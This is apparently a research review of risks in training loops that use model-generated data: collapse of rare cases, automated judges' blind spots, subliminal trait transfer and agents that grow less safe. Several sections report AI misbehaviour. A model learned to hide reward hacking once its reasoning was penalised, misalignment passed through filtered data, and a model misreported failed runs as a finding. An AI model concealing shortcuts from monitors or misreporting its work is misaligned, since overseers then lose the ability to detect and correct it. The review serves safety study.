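The experiment used only 100 questions per subject, so chance alone moves a score by about 5 points. None of the three mixtures was purely real text, so some of the loss may come from repeated fine-tuning rather than from generated data. The paper's main text and appendix define the mixing ratio in opposite ways. The results fit the main text's definition, under which the mixture with the most generated data did the most harm.

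Training on text about world religions slowed the loss of accuracy in that subject about 15-fold, from 0.84 to 0.05 points per generation. This suggests that generated data is safer when it stays close to the facts that matter, but this approach protects only the subjects that someone thought to include.

### How an average hides the loss of rare cases

The drug interaction described earlier appears in one request in 1,000. If the model used to handle 90 per cent of these requests correctly and now handles none, its overall accuracy falls by 0.09 percentage points. An improvement of 0.1 points on all other requests would more than offset that. A random test of 1,000 requests contains about one such case, which is too few to reveal the change. Average loss can also hide the failure, because it weights each case by how often it occurs, not by how much harm a mistake would do.

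Collapse makes this worse because it affects some cases more than others. *SynthSentry* (2026), which describes a detector for generated text in training data, cites theoretical work showing that collapse cuts off the rare end of a distribution. The paper therefore favours measures sensitive to rare cases over averages.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw this in a generator of face images. Under accumulation, the model preserved major variation, such as gender, but no longer seemed to produce glasses and accessories. It could still reconstruct a real photograph of a face with glasses, so it had kept the ability to produce them but rarely generated them. A successor trained only on its output would have had few examples of glasses to train on.

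Counting the examples in a rare category is not always enough either. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) repeatedly trained an image generator on a mixture of fresh real clothing images and its predecessor's output, which they had slightly distorted. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57 per cent of their original share. The distortion had changed other images just enough for the classifier to label them as bags, while moving real-looking bags away from the centre of the category. Similarly, a text dataset could keep the same number of "medical emergency" examples while vague emergencies replaced clear ones.

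### Whether a filter can take the place of real data

Most collapse experiments train on everything a model generates, but development loops usually filter that output first. Feng et al. (2025) found in *Beyond Model Collapse* that even imperfect verifiers can prevent collapse in transformers that compute matrix eigenvalues and in language models that summarise news.

*Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that recursive training makes errors grow exponentially unless there is enough real data. It also proves that a model can prevent this without an outside verifier, even when all the training data is generated, if it uses its own internal confidence scores to filter its outputs.

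Such a guarantee can hold only where confidence is a good guide to correctness, because the filter has no other evidence of which answers are right. A confidence filter would have added the Gemma model's wrong answer about ancient India, which had a probability of 0.981, to the next training set ahead of the earlier right one. The theorem also guarantees stability, not new knowledge. Before relying on it, a developer should check on real, labelled examples how often the model's most confident answers are wrong, and repeat the check each round because training can change how well confidence predicts correctness.

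*Self-Verified Distillation* (Lee and Liang, 2026) applies a similar idea to mathematics, science and coding. A model answers questions that have no answer key, checks its own solutions when prompted to, and trains on those it approves. Here too, the filter shares the model's mistakes. The next section reports how many wrong answers such filters let through.

### New ability or easier access to old ability

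Even a perfect filter can only select from what the model produces. In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, Strozzi (2026) tested whether training on verified outputs extends a model's abilities or only makes it better at expressing those it already has.

Each task is to write a short program that transforms text, such as names or dates, in the way two examples show. An exact interpreter runs each program on hidden examples, so a judge's error cannot let a wrong answer pass. The generator is a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, and no stronger model is involved. In each round, the generator attempts new tasks, and the next generator trains on the programs that pass.

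Strozzi compared the generators before and after two such rounds by giving each either 8 or 64 attempts per task. A task counted as solved if at least one attempt was right.

| Task set | Attempts | Before self-training | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8 | 46.0% | 53.0% |
| Easy | 64 | 68.0% | 61.5% |
| Hard | 8 | 38.0% | 46.0% |
| Hard | 64 | 57.5% | 52.5% |

The trained model solved more tasks than the original when each had 8 attempts, but the original solved more with 64. Self-training had made some rare correct solutions common, but the model could no longer find others. The original also overtook the trained model in all four independent repetitions of the training. The average gain shrank from round to round, from 7.2 to 1.9 points on the easy tasks and from 5.1 to 2.8 on the hard ones.

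The number of distinct correct programs per solved task in the training data rose from 2.79 to 4.05, while the range of tasks the trained model could solve with many attempts narrowed. A team that monitored only the diversity of its generated data would have seen an improvement and missed the narrowing.

Strozzi's result covers one small model, one kind of task and two rounds. Each generator trained only on the current round's programs, which replaced the older data, so the experiment does not show whether keeping that data would have prevented the narrowing. Strozzi also cites a counterexample from Liu and co-workers, in which a model trained with much longer reinforcement learning, on varied tasks and with controls on how far it drifted, solved problems that the original model failed at any number of attempts. Self-training can therefore add ability under some conditions, but a higher score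 with few attempts does not show that it has. Comparing the old and new models over many attempts is a better test.

### Choosing the mixture and protecting the real data

The best ratio of generated to real data varies by task. When Kazdan and colleagues fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on instruction data, adding some generated data helped if they had 1,024 or fewer real examples, and the best amount to add was about 1,024 generated examples. With more real examples, adding generated data almost always made the model worse. They filtered the generated text only by length, so a good quality filter could change this threshold.

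A developer can look for the equivalent threshold by training models on the same real examples plus no generated examples, an equal number, or several times as many, then scoring each model on real held-out data. *Should I Use This Synthetic Dataset for Training?* (2026) presents this comparison as a statistical test designed to reach a decision with as few real test examples as possible, since each one may need a physical measurement or a person's label.

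Money for more data is usually better spent on new real questions. In experiments on physics and mathematics, *When Does Generating More Help?* (2026) found that a new real question was generally worth more than another generated answer to an old one. When no new real questions were available, generating more answers to the existing ones worked better than adding model-written questions based on them, for the same total number of examples.

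The developer should also reserve part of every training set for real data, because under random sampling the real share shrinks as generated data accumulates. Suppose a pool began with 10,000 real examples and gained 10,000 generated ones in each of nine rounds. A random training set of 10,000 then contains about 1,000 real examples, and there is a 37 per cent chance that none of them shows a case that occurs once in 1,000 real examples. If half the training set is reserved for real data, the chance falls to 0.7 per cent. The developer can keep real and generated data separate by labelling each generated item when the loop creates it, whereas people who collect text from the web often cannot tell which of it a model wrote.

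Keeping all the data also keeps bad generated batches in the pool, as happens in *Sage-Evolve-Preview*. If the data is labeled by origin and round, a developer can later remove a faulty batch without touching the real data.

Rare, high-stakes cases need their own test set. Finding 200 examples of a one-in-1,000 case by random sampling would take about 200,000 requests, so someone has to collect them deliberately. They have to come from real data, because a model that has stopped producing a case will not write tests for it either. With 200 examples, a fall in accuracy from 90 to 80 per cent is nearly three times the standard error of the difference. A further check is to count the rare cases in each generated batch, and read some of them, before the next model trains on it. This could catch a problem like that of the face generator, which could reconstruct glasses but seldom drew them.

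## Measuring the errors that an automated judge lets through

A judge filters the outputs of the student, which is the model that the loop trains. The judge can accept a wrong output or reject a right one. The number of wrong outputs that get through depends on the student's error rate q, which is the share of its outputs that are wrong, and the judge's blind-spot rate β, which is the share of those wrong outputs that the judge accepts.

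Suppose the student gets 40 per cent of its answers wrong and the judge accepts a quarter of the wrong ones. Of 100 answers, 40 are wrong and 10 of those pass (qβ = 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10). If the judge also accepts all 60 correct answers, one in seven of the 70 accepted answers is wrong. Someone who relied on the verdicts would put the student's error rate at 30 per cent instead of 40 and would believe that every accepted answer was correct.

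Real judges also reject some correct outputs. If f is the share of correct outputs that the judge rejects, the share of errors among the accepted ones is:

qβ / (qβ + (1 − q)(1 − f))

With f at 15 per cent, the judge accepts 51 of the 60 correct outputs, and the share of errors among accepted outputs rises from 14.3 to 16.4 per cent. A judge that rejects more good and bad outputs alike therefore does not produce cleaner training data.

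### Why training leaves the errors the judge misses

In a corrective loop, a stronger model called the teacher replaces each answer that the judge rejects, and the student trains on the replacements. The errors that the judge accepts never enter this training. Rajput and colleagues describe the effect with a simple model that follows caught and missed errors separately. Suppose each round of training removes half of the errors the judge catches and none of those it misses. Starting from the example above, the numbers per 100 outputs are:

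| Round | Errors caught | Errors missed | All errors | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 | 10 | 40.0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 15.0 | 10 | 25.0 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 10 | 17.5 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 10 | 13.8 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 10 | 10.9 | 0.91 |

The student has improved, and the judge now rejects fewer than 1% of outputs. But as many wrong outputs pass as at the start, and β has risen from 0.25 to 0.91 although nobody changed the judge.

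The loop's error floor is the level at which the accepted errors settle. In a corrective loop, the starting value of qβ, here 10 per cent, is a rough upper estimate of the floor, because learning to avoid visible errors can also fix some hidden ones. If removing every five visible errors also removed one hidden error, the floor would be 10 − 30/5 = 4 per cent.

If the loop also trains on the outputs the judge accepts, the hidden errors can grow. If they grow by 5 per cent a round (r = 1.05 in the earlier recurrence) and nothing offsets the growth, 10 hidden errors per 100 outputs become 12.8 after five rounds and 26.5 after 20.

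### Blind spots in real judges

β usually goes unmeasured because measuring it requires knowing which outputs are wrong, and a team that already knew that would not need a judge. Rajput and colleagues measured it in August 2026 using mathematics problems whose answers they hid from the judge. The judge received each problem with the student's worked solution and classified the solution as correct or incorrect. A program then compared the student's final answer with the answer key. The researchers used these comparisons only for measurement, so the results never influenced what the system delivered or trained on.

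The study concerns cascades, which save money by letting a cheap model answer every question and escalating to an expensive model only when a judge rejects the answer. The students were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the judges were OpenAI models. The problems came from GSM8K, which contains school word problems, and from the two hardest levels of MATH, which contains competition problems.

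With GPT-4o mini judging GSM8K answers, β was 0.12 for the smallest student (95 per cent interval 0.08 to 0.17) and 0.55 for the student with 14 billion parameters (0.44 to 0.66). Differences among students with 7 to 32 billion parameters were within chance. The paper attributes the increase to more capable students making subtler, more convincing errors. The difficulty of the problems may also contribute, because a small student also fails easy problems, which the judge can solve itself, whereas a large student's errors are mostly on hard ones. Comparing the students only on problems that all of them got wrong would help separate these explanations.

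A better student does not guarantee fewer accepted errors. Suppose, for illustration, that the small student is wrong on 60 per cent of problems and the large one on 20 per cent. With the measured values of β, the judge accepts 7.2 wrong answers per 100 from the small student and 11 from the large one. If it rejects no correct answers, errors make up 15 per cent of the small student's accepted answers and 12 per cent of the large one's, so the training data is only slightly cleaner even though the large student makes a third as many errors.

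A stronger judge misses fewer errors. On the hard MATH problems, with the 7-billion-parameter student, β was 0.42 for GPT-4o mini, 0.09 for GPT-5 mini and 0.05 for GPT-4.1. The difference between the last two could be due to chance. However, GPT-4.1 rejected 46 per cent of the answers when only 39 per cent were wrong, so it rejected roughly 15 per cent of the correct ones. In a cascade, every rejection triggers a call to the expensive model, so nearly half of the questions saved no money. A loop that only filters training data would instead lose correct examples.

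### An error estimate that stayed near 3 per cent

Rajput and colleagues then ran the corrective loop on GSM8K with the 7-billion-parameter student and GPT-4o mini as the judge. The system estimated its error rate from the judge's assessments of the answers it delivered. That estimate stayed near 3 per cent in every round, while the true error rate ranged from 14 to 32 per cent.

The estimate was bound to be too low because the judge had already accepted most of the delivered answers, and running it again with the same settings gives the same verdict. This check can therefore detect errors only in the teacher's replacements, but the true error also includes the student's errors that the judge accepted.

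The loop also made the student worse. Without corrective training, the delivered error stayed near 13 per cent. The researchers tried the training on students of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, with teachers from OpenAI and a larger Qwen model, and it never helped. Eventually it broke the students' answer format, and their error rate approached 100 per cent. The study shows that a judge-based estimate can miss a severe decline, but it does not measure an error floor in a working loop.

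Each training run used a single random seed, so a repeated run could develop differently from round to round. The gap between 3 per cent and at least 14 per cent is probably too large for the choice of seed to explain. The comparisons of β across students and judges involved no training, but each value was calculated from only about 70 to 170 wrong answers. Both collections are public and several years old, so the judges may have memorised some of the answers, in which case their blind spots would be larger on new problems.

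The researchers simulated a loop that does improve its student, using an artificial task with ten possible answers and 20 seeds. The judge accepted every answer to inputs in a fixed region, which gave it a β of 0.76. Over eight rounds of corrective training, the student's error rate fell from 44 to 30 per cent. The delivered error fell from 33 to 25 per cent before levelling off, while the judge-based estimate was 4.6 per cent. When the loop also trained on accepted outputs, the delivered error levelled off at 30 per cent. Because the researchers had built the blind region into the judge, the delivered error was almost certain to level off above zero. The level it reached is more informative, because it shows that training on visible errors also fixed some of the hidden ones.

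### Judges that share the student's mistakes

Adding more judges helps if they miss different errors. In the simulation, four judges with independent blind regions reduced the floor from 25 to 14 per cent when any one of them could reject an output, but this took four times as much judging. Two judges that each miss a quarter of the errors will together miss about 6 per cent if their misses are independent, but 25 per cent if they miss the same ones. Language models trained on similar data are unlikely to miss errors independently.

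One reason is self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs or those of related models. Panickssery and colleagues (2024), cited by Rajput and colleagues, found that language models recognise and favour text they generated. Recent models still show this preference. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, yet the models preferred their own output to better human work. A loop with such a judge could replace good human examples with worse generated ones and record each replacement as an improvement.

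A judge and a student can also share failure modes, so that both accept the same wrong answer, whoever wrote it. In an example from *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget so low that 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer. It then mistakenly reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A judge that interpreted the experiment in the same way would probably accept the report, even if it had no preference for GPT-6 Astra's writing.

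A developer can test whether a judge accepts wrong answers because of their wording or their reasoning by having an unrelated model change only the wording. If the judge then accepts fewer of them, the original wording had helped them pass. If it accepts as many as before, the cause is the faulty reasoning, and hiding the author's identity or style will not help.

Using a judge from another company reduces both risks but does not remove the blind spot. In the cascade study, the students and judges came from different companies, and β still reached 0.55. The same weaknesses matter when a loop tunes prompts to raise a judge's scores or lets the proposer write its own tests.

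### Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

Checking solutions against an answer key catches every wrong final answer but can let wrong reasoning through. A solution that states 9 × 5 = 50 and still arrives at the correct total passes, and a model trained on it learns the faulty step. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (Zhang, 2026) tested a stricter filter called Verified Self-Improvement.

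In each of five rounds, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters wrote eight solutions to each of 7,473 GSM8K problems and trained on those that passed. The strict filter required a correct final answer and three further checks:

- A program extracted the arithmetic steps and recomputed them, and at least 80 per cent had to be right.
- A named quantity could not change greatly between distant steps without explanation.
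- Values had to make sense, so a number of people could not be negative or fractional.

In the first round, the answer key alone accepted 46,836 solutions and the strict filter 30,983. About a third of the solutions with correct answers therefore failed at least one check of the reasoning. Zhang compared both filters with no filter and with a majority vote, which needs no answer key and keeps the solutions whose answer is the most common of the eight. Accuracy on separate test problems was:

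| Filter | Start | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 82.1% | 78.1% | 73.2% |
| Majority vote | 80.5% | 84.0% | 86.1% | 85.1% |
| Correct answer | 80.5% | 84.8% | 86.6% | 85.8% |
| Correct answer and reasoning | 80.5% | 84.2% | 88.2% | 91.0% |

After one round, the filter that used the answer key alone was slightly ahead, so a team that compared the filters then would have chosen the less effective one. By round 5, the strict filter led by 5.2 points. This is about four times the standard error for a test of 1,319 problems, although that standard error does not account for differences between training runs. On MATH problems, which the training had not used, accuracy rose from 45.5 to 51.2 per cent with the strict filter and to 46.2 per cent with the answer key alone.

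The strict filter still has gaps. A solution with one wrong step in five meets the 80 per cent threshold, and a solution passes the arithmetic check automatically if the program cannot extract any steps from it. In round 5, the program could not extract steps from about a fifth of the correct-answer solutions from the model trained with the answer key alone. The method also needs known answers and steps that a program can recompute, which essays and research plans lack.

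Zhang reports that, among solutions with correct answers, the share passing all the checks rose over the rounds. This is weak evidence of better reasoning, because the loop had selected solutions using those same checks. The accuracy on separate problems is stronger evidence.

### How a penalty hid a model's shortcuts

Penalising a model for writing about a shortcut is riskier than recomputing a sum to test whether a step is correct, because the model can stop mentioning the shortcut and still take it.

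Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. During training, terms related to reward hacking became 61 per cent less frequent, while solution features associated with reward hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

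A monitor that looks only for such mentions has a blind-spot rate at least as high as the unmentioned share. If the number of hacks grew in proportion to the suspicious features, then for every 100 hacks at the start (11 unmentioned), there were 126 at the end (46 unmentioned). Someone who tracked only the telltale words would have seen a large improvement.

In a comparable run where the penalty did not reach the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's conclusion that pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. Google cites the case as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

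Leaving the reasoning out of the penalty may not be enough. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports a similar effect from a KL penalty, a common training term that discourages a model from drifting from its original behaviour. With this penalty, a model learned to hack its tasks while its reasoning described a genuine attempt to solve them, possibly because the original model rarely wrote about cheating and the penalty therefore discouraged such text. A loop that searches written reasoning for shortcuts should also check the finished work for them, for instance by running a program on inputs that its visible tests do not cover.

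### How to measure a judge's blind spot

The first step is to collect tasks with known answers that resemble the loop's real work. Unpublished tasks are best, since a judge may remember public ones, and neither the student nor the judge should train on any of the tasks collected. The current student answers the tasks, and the judge assesses the answers with the same prompt and settings as in the loop, but without the answer key. β is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and f is the share of correct answers that it rejects.

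The result needs a confidence interval. If the student gets 160 of 400 tasks wrong and the judge accepts 40 of those, β is 0.25, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.19 to 0.32 (by Wilson's method, which the cascade study also used). With q at 40 per cent, between 7.6 and 12.9 per cent of all outputs could be wrong but accepted, before allowing for uncertainty in q.

The precision of the estimate of β depends on the number of wrong answers, not the number of tasks. A student that gets 5 per cent of tasks wrong produces only 20 wrong answers in 400 tasks. If the judge accepts five of them, the estimate is again 0.25, but the interval runs from 0.11 to 0.47. At that error rate, it would take about 3,200 tasks to collect 160 wrong answers. Even a judge that accepts none of 30 wrong answers could still have a β of about 0.10.

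For work without an answer key, people can check random samples of accepted and rejected outputs. In the opening example, an audit of 200 accepted outputs would find about 29 errors, give or take 10, which is enough to show that a judge-based estimate of zero is wrong. Random audits are less useful for reducing errors. When Rajput and colleagues audited 40 per cent of the items in their simulation and trained on the corrections, the error floor fell only from 25 to 22 per cent, because most of the audited items were outside the judge's blind region.

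The team should repeat the measurement after every update to the student, the judge or the judge's prompt. By the end of the five-round example, 10.9 per cent of outputs are wrong. A team using the original β of 0.25 would expect 2.7 per cent of all outputs to be wrong but accepted, but the actual figure is still 10 per cent.

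## Testing for harm carried by data that looks clean

A judge can reject an output only if something in it looks wrong. In several recent experiments, a model picked up an unwanted trait from training data that neither people nor other models could fault. Agents have also become less safe by learning from their own harmless work. A team that checks only the content of its training data will miss both problems, so it also has to test the updated model and know which model wrote the data.

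### How subliminal learning works

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave the hidden transfer of traits its name. They make a teacher by prompting or fine-tuning a copy of a model to show a trait, such as a liking for owls. The teacher writes data on an unrelated subject, such as continuations of number lists, and a filter removes every reference to the trait. They then train a student, which is a fresh copy of the original model, on the remaining data.

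In the number experiment, the filter enforces a strict format that excludes words. A second student, the control, trains on numbers from the original model without the owl prompt, to show how much of any change comes merely from training on numbers. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), which summarises the version published in *Nature* in April 2026, reports that with GPT-4.1 as teacher and student, the student named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60 per cent of the time, against 12 per cent for the control. The effect also occurred when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning.

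The same method can transmit misalignment, here a tendency to give harmful or malicious answers. The researchers took numbers from a misaligned teacher and removed those with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. Students trained on the rest still gave harmful answers more often. In another version, the teacher solved mathematics problems, and the filter kept only solutions with a correct answer and unobjectionable reasoning. Its students also became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not. Like the strictest filter in the previous section, this one checks both answer and reasoning, but it cannot detect misalignment transmitted through correct solutions.

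In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a change in a teacher model's behavior passes to its student. They changed two teachers by steering, which adds a fixed direction to a model's internal activations, and trained the students only on harmless examples. On 100 test prompts from a jailbreak benchmark, the transfer ratio reached 0.61 for Qwen2.5 and 0.32 for Llama 2. They did not filter the training text for the trait, though, so some of the transfer may have come through visible features such as tone.

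Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy raised a similar doubt about the original study in Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, suspecting that the filter had left meaningful references in the data. The evidence is mostly against this. Cloud and colleagues tried to identify the affected examples by reading many of them and by asking language models, but could not do so reliably. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the number experiment and trained a simple classifier to distinguish the teacher's sequences from the control's. Given one sequence from each, the classifier would rank them correctly 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

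An edge that small is useless for filtering single examples. If it is real, it might still reveal the trait in a whole dataset. If scores follow a bell curve, the average scores of two sets of 10,000 sequences would differ by about seven times the standard error. But building such a classifier requires examples with and without the trait, so someone must already suspect what the trait is.

### Why a shared starting model matters

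Cloud and colleagues prove that one sufficiently small training step on any output of the teacher moves the student towards the teacher, provided that both started from the same weights. A simplified version of the argument is short. Suppose the trait shifted the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. On a given input, the teacher's output then differs from the original model's by about JΔ, where J is a matrix that records how each output changes with each weight. The student starts from the original weights and takes one step, of size η, to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's. Its weights move by:

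ηJᵀJΔ

The dot product of this movement and the teacher's shift is Δᵀ(ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖², which cannot be negative. The student therefore either moves towards the teacher or does not move, whatever the input was about.

A constructed example with two weights, a and b, shows how much of a trait can pass to a student this way. The weight a is the strength of the trait. Both weights are 0 in the original model, and the teacher has a = 1 and b = 0. On one number prompt the model outputs 0.2a + 0.9b, so the teacher gives 0.2 and the original model gives 0. A student that starts from the original model and trains on this prompt until it matches the teacher ends at about a = 0.05 and b = 0.21, so it acquires about 5 per cent of the trait. If the student also trains on a second prompt, where the output is 0.2a − 0.9b and the teacher again gives 0.2, the only weights that match both answers are a = 1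 and b = 0. The student then acquires the whole trait from two prompts unrelated to it.

A different base model might compute −0.2a + 0.9b on the first prompt. Matching the teacher's 0.2 would then push a below zero. This is roughly why the effect failed when Cloud and colleagues paired unrelated models. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a Qwen2.5 student. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did transmit traits to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint, so models with different product names may still share an origin.

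The theorem covers only a single step and does not predict how strong the trait becomes. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) follows a small network for handwritten digits through a full training run. The student copies only outputs that do not stand for digits. On 78 per cent of steps, the change that brought it closer to its teacher also improved its digit recognition, but only barely. The average cosine similarity between the direction of that change and the direction that improves digit recognition was 0.0075, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The students still reached an average accuracy of 55 per cent, against 10 per cent for guessing. Individual runs ranged from 26 to 76 per cent, so the size of the effect is hard to predict even in a tiny model.

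### Where the effect appears and where it fails

The replication by van der Weijden and colleagues confirmed the effect in Qwen2.5-7B. It was weaker in Gemma 3 and almost absent in Ministral 8B, and the researchers do not know why. Students picked up preferences for politicians more strongly than preferences for animals. In one Qwen experiment, the student named Donald Trump in about 78 per cent of completions, compared with 0.06 per cent for the control. The effect reversed for elephants, dogs and tigers, which students named less often after training on numbers from a teacher that favoured them.

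Their experiments also produced side effects that a test for the intended trait would miss. Qwen normally declined to name a favourite politician in 20 to 25 per cent of completions, but declined less often after the training. In the animal experiments, the share of valid answers fell from about 99 to about 50 per cent.

More complicated traits may be harder to transmit. In a LessWrong discussion of *Subliminal Learning*, one of the researchers reported that they had failed to pass on wealth-seeking behaviour, and that a model trained on numbers generated by an owl-loving model might also start to like other birds. Most of the evidence still concerns favourite animals, where a model's answers are easy to count.

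Rewriting the data does not reliably remove the signal. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), the teacher paraphrased ordinary text, and strict checks confirmed that each paraphrase kept the original meaning. The student's preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins and by 18.1 points when it contradicted the preference. A loop that has a model rephrase its data to clean it may therefore add that model's traits to the data.

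A student model can pick up misalignment from its teacher without training on text the teacher wrote. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher only supplies a probability for each token. Misalignment still passed to the student, and more strongly than when the student imitated the teacher's text. Filtering the teacher's text could not have prevented this, because the training set contained none of it. With the teacher fixed, changing the data changed how much misalignment the student picked up, while the teacher determined which kinds of task were most affected.

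### What happens over many rounds

How serious a hidden trait is for a loop depends on whether it grows. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) passed a preference for owls through ten generations of Qwen2.5-7B. Each generation was a fresh copy of the original model, trained only on numbers its predecessor generated. The first teachers mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal. Their students did so in 55.6 per cent of answers, and the tenth generation in 21.1 per cent. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 attempts.

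After the first step, the trait therefore kept about 90 per cent of its strength per generation, or r = 0.9 in the earlier recurrence. The estimate comes from three chains, two of which the researchers chose because their teachers produced many usable number lists. A teacher whose output mostly fails the filter passes on much less of the trait.

A model can keep a trait that a test no longer detects. When Vo and colleagues removed the system prompt used in training, the tenth generation mentioned owls in none of 180 answers, but its internal activations were still shifted in the teachers' direction on every question. They then added the shift from these students to the original model, again without a system prompt, and it mentioned owls in 18.9 per cent of answers. Adding shifts from control models produced no mentions of owls. A team that tested only without the prompt would have passed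 a model that still showed the trait in normal use.

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven traits, including flattery and misalignment, would grow over repeated rounds of finetuning when the trait was left visible in the data. When each round restarted from the original model, traits mostly held steady or faded. Only 12 of the 270 runs that trained on generated documents amplified the trait. One chat model's superstitious optimism grew when the chain of finetuning rounds began with 24 examples and faded when it began with 26. When traits grew, the writing usually became less coherent, and in one case the answers ended up almost all emojis.

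Preference training, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another, gave a different result. In each round, the model was trained to favour the latest model's answers over the original model's. When training continued from the latest weights, traits reliably grew stronger, often while the text stayed fairly coherent. Restarting from the original weights each round mostly stopped this. Developers should restart this way when they can, especially when the loop's own outputs are the preferred examples.

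### Safety lost through ordinary self-improvement

A loop can make a system less safe even if nobody plants a trait. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (ICLR 2026), Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use "misevolution" to mean harmful changes that arise while an agent improves itself. They tested four routes: retraining the model, accumulating memory, making or importing tools, and rearranging the steps the agent follows to handle a task (its workflow).

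| Route | Measure | Before | After | After a simple repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Safe responses, 7-billion-parameter Absolute-Zero | above 62.8% | 59.5% | 62.8% |
| Memory | Refusals of harmful coding requests, Qwen3-Coder-480B | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Tools | Refusals of software with hidden malicious code, Qwen3-235B | no comparison | 7.3% | 69.0% |
| Workflow | Refusals of harmful coding requests, Qwen2.5-72B | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

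In Absolute-Zero, a single model invents coding tasks and trains on solving them. Its safety declined gradually over 200 training steps, although the data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Several Absolute-Zero models started from base models, which have little safety training to lose. The decline in SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer, is stronger evidence because it refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites before it trained on tasks of its own choosing, but did neither afterwards.

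The memory experiment did not change the model's weights. The agent worked through three rounds of software repairs and wrote down strategies that had succeeded. With those notes in its prompt, it refused fewer harmful requests and carried out 20.6 per cent of them, up from 0.6 per cent.

A single event can start such a change. In one simulation, a customer-service agent behaved stably until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then concluded that refunds earn good ratings, and its safety collapsed by round 60. In 40 similar cases from sales, service, medicine and finance, some leading models chose the action that had earned good ratings in the past over the user's or the company's interest more than 60 per cent of the time, while none did so without memories of those ratings.

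Shao and colleagues tested tool reuse by giving each agent two related tasks. For example, the agent might write a program to unpack archives in the first task, then reuse it in the second on an archive that an attacker could have prepared. Across eight models, 65.5 per cent of the second tasks ended unsafely. The experiment shows that agents make and reuse flawed tools, but it doesn't show that reuse made the agents less safe, because it has no earlier, safer version of them for comparison.

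The workflow result has a simple explanation. AFlow, a program that searches for better workflows, had selected one that generates three solutions and picks the best, which improves coding scores and did not look dangerous to a reader. Suppose each attempt independently refuses a harmful request 36.3 per cent of the time, and the selection step picks a refusal only when all three attempts refuse. Then 0.363³, or 4.8 per cent, of requests end in refusal. Shao and colleagues measured 5.6 per cent. This account is rough, because attempts by one model are not independent, but it fits their observation that the selection step favoured the more detailed and more harmful answer.

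The repairs were mostly one or two sentences in a prompt, such as telling the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself. The researchers gave the model a short round of safety training. None of the three systems that had been measured earlier returned to its original level.

### Harmless experience that makes an agent less careful

In a later study, *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Findings of ACL 2026), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues isolated the role of memory. They let agents collect experience only from harmless web and household tasks, then gave them harmful tasks and measured the attack success rate, the share they carried out. In a first set of tests, with a memory fixed in advance, this rate rose for all seven models on all three benchmarks.

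Extra text in a prompt can itself degrade a model, so the researchers ran a control. They replaced the retrieved experience with equally long additions to the general instructions. On BrowserART, a set of harmful web tasks, the attack success rates with a continually updated memory were:

| Model | Before | With experience | With longer instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
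| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The content of the experience therefore caused most of the harm. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards action, because every stored example shows how to finish a task and none shows when to decline one. Retrieving more examples at a time made the agents even less safe.

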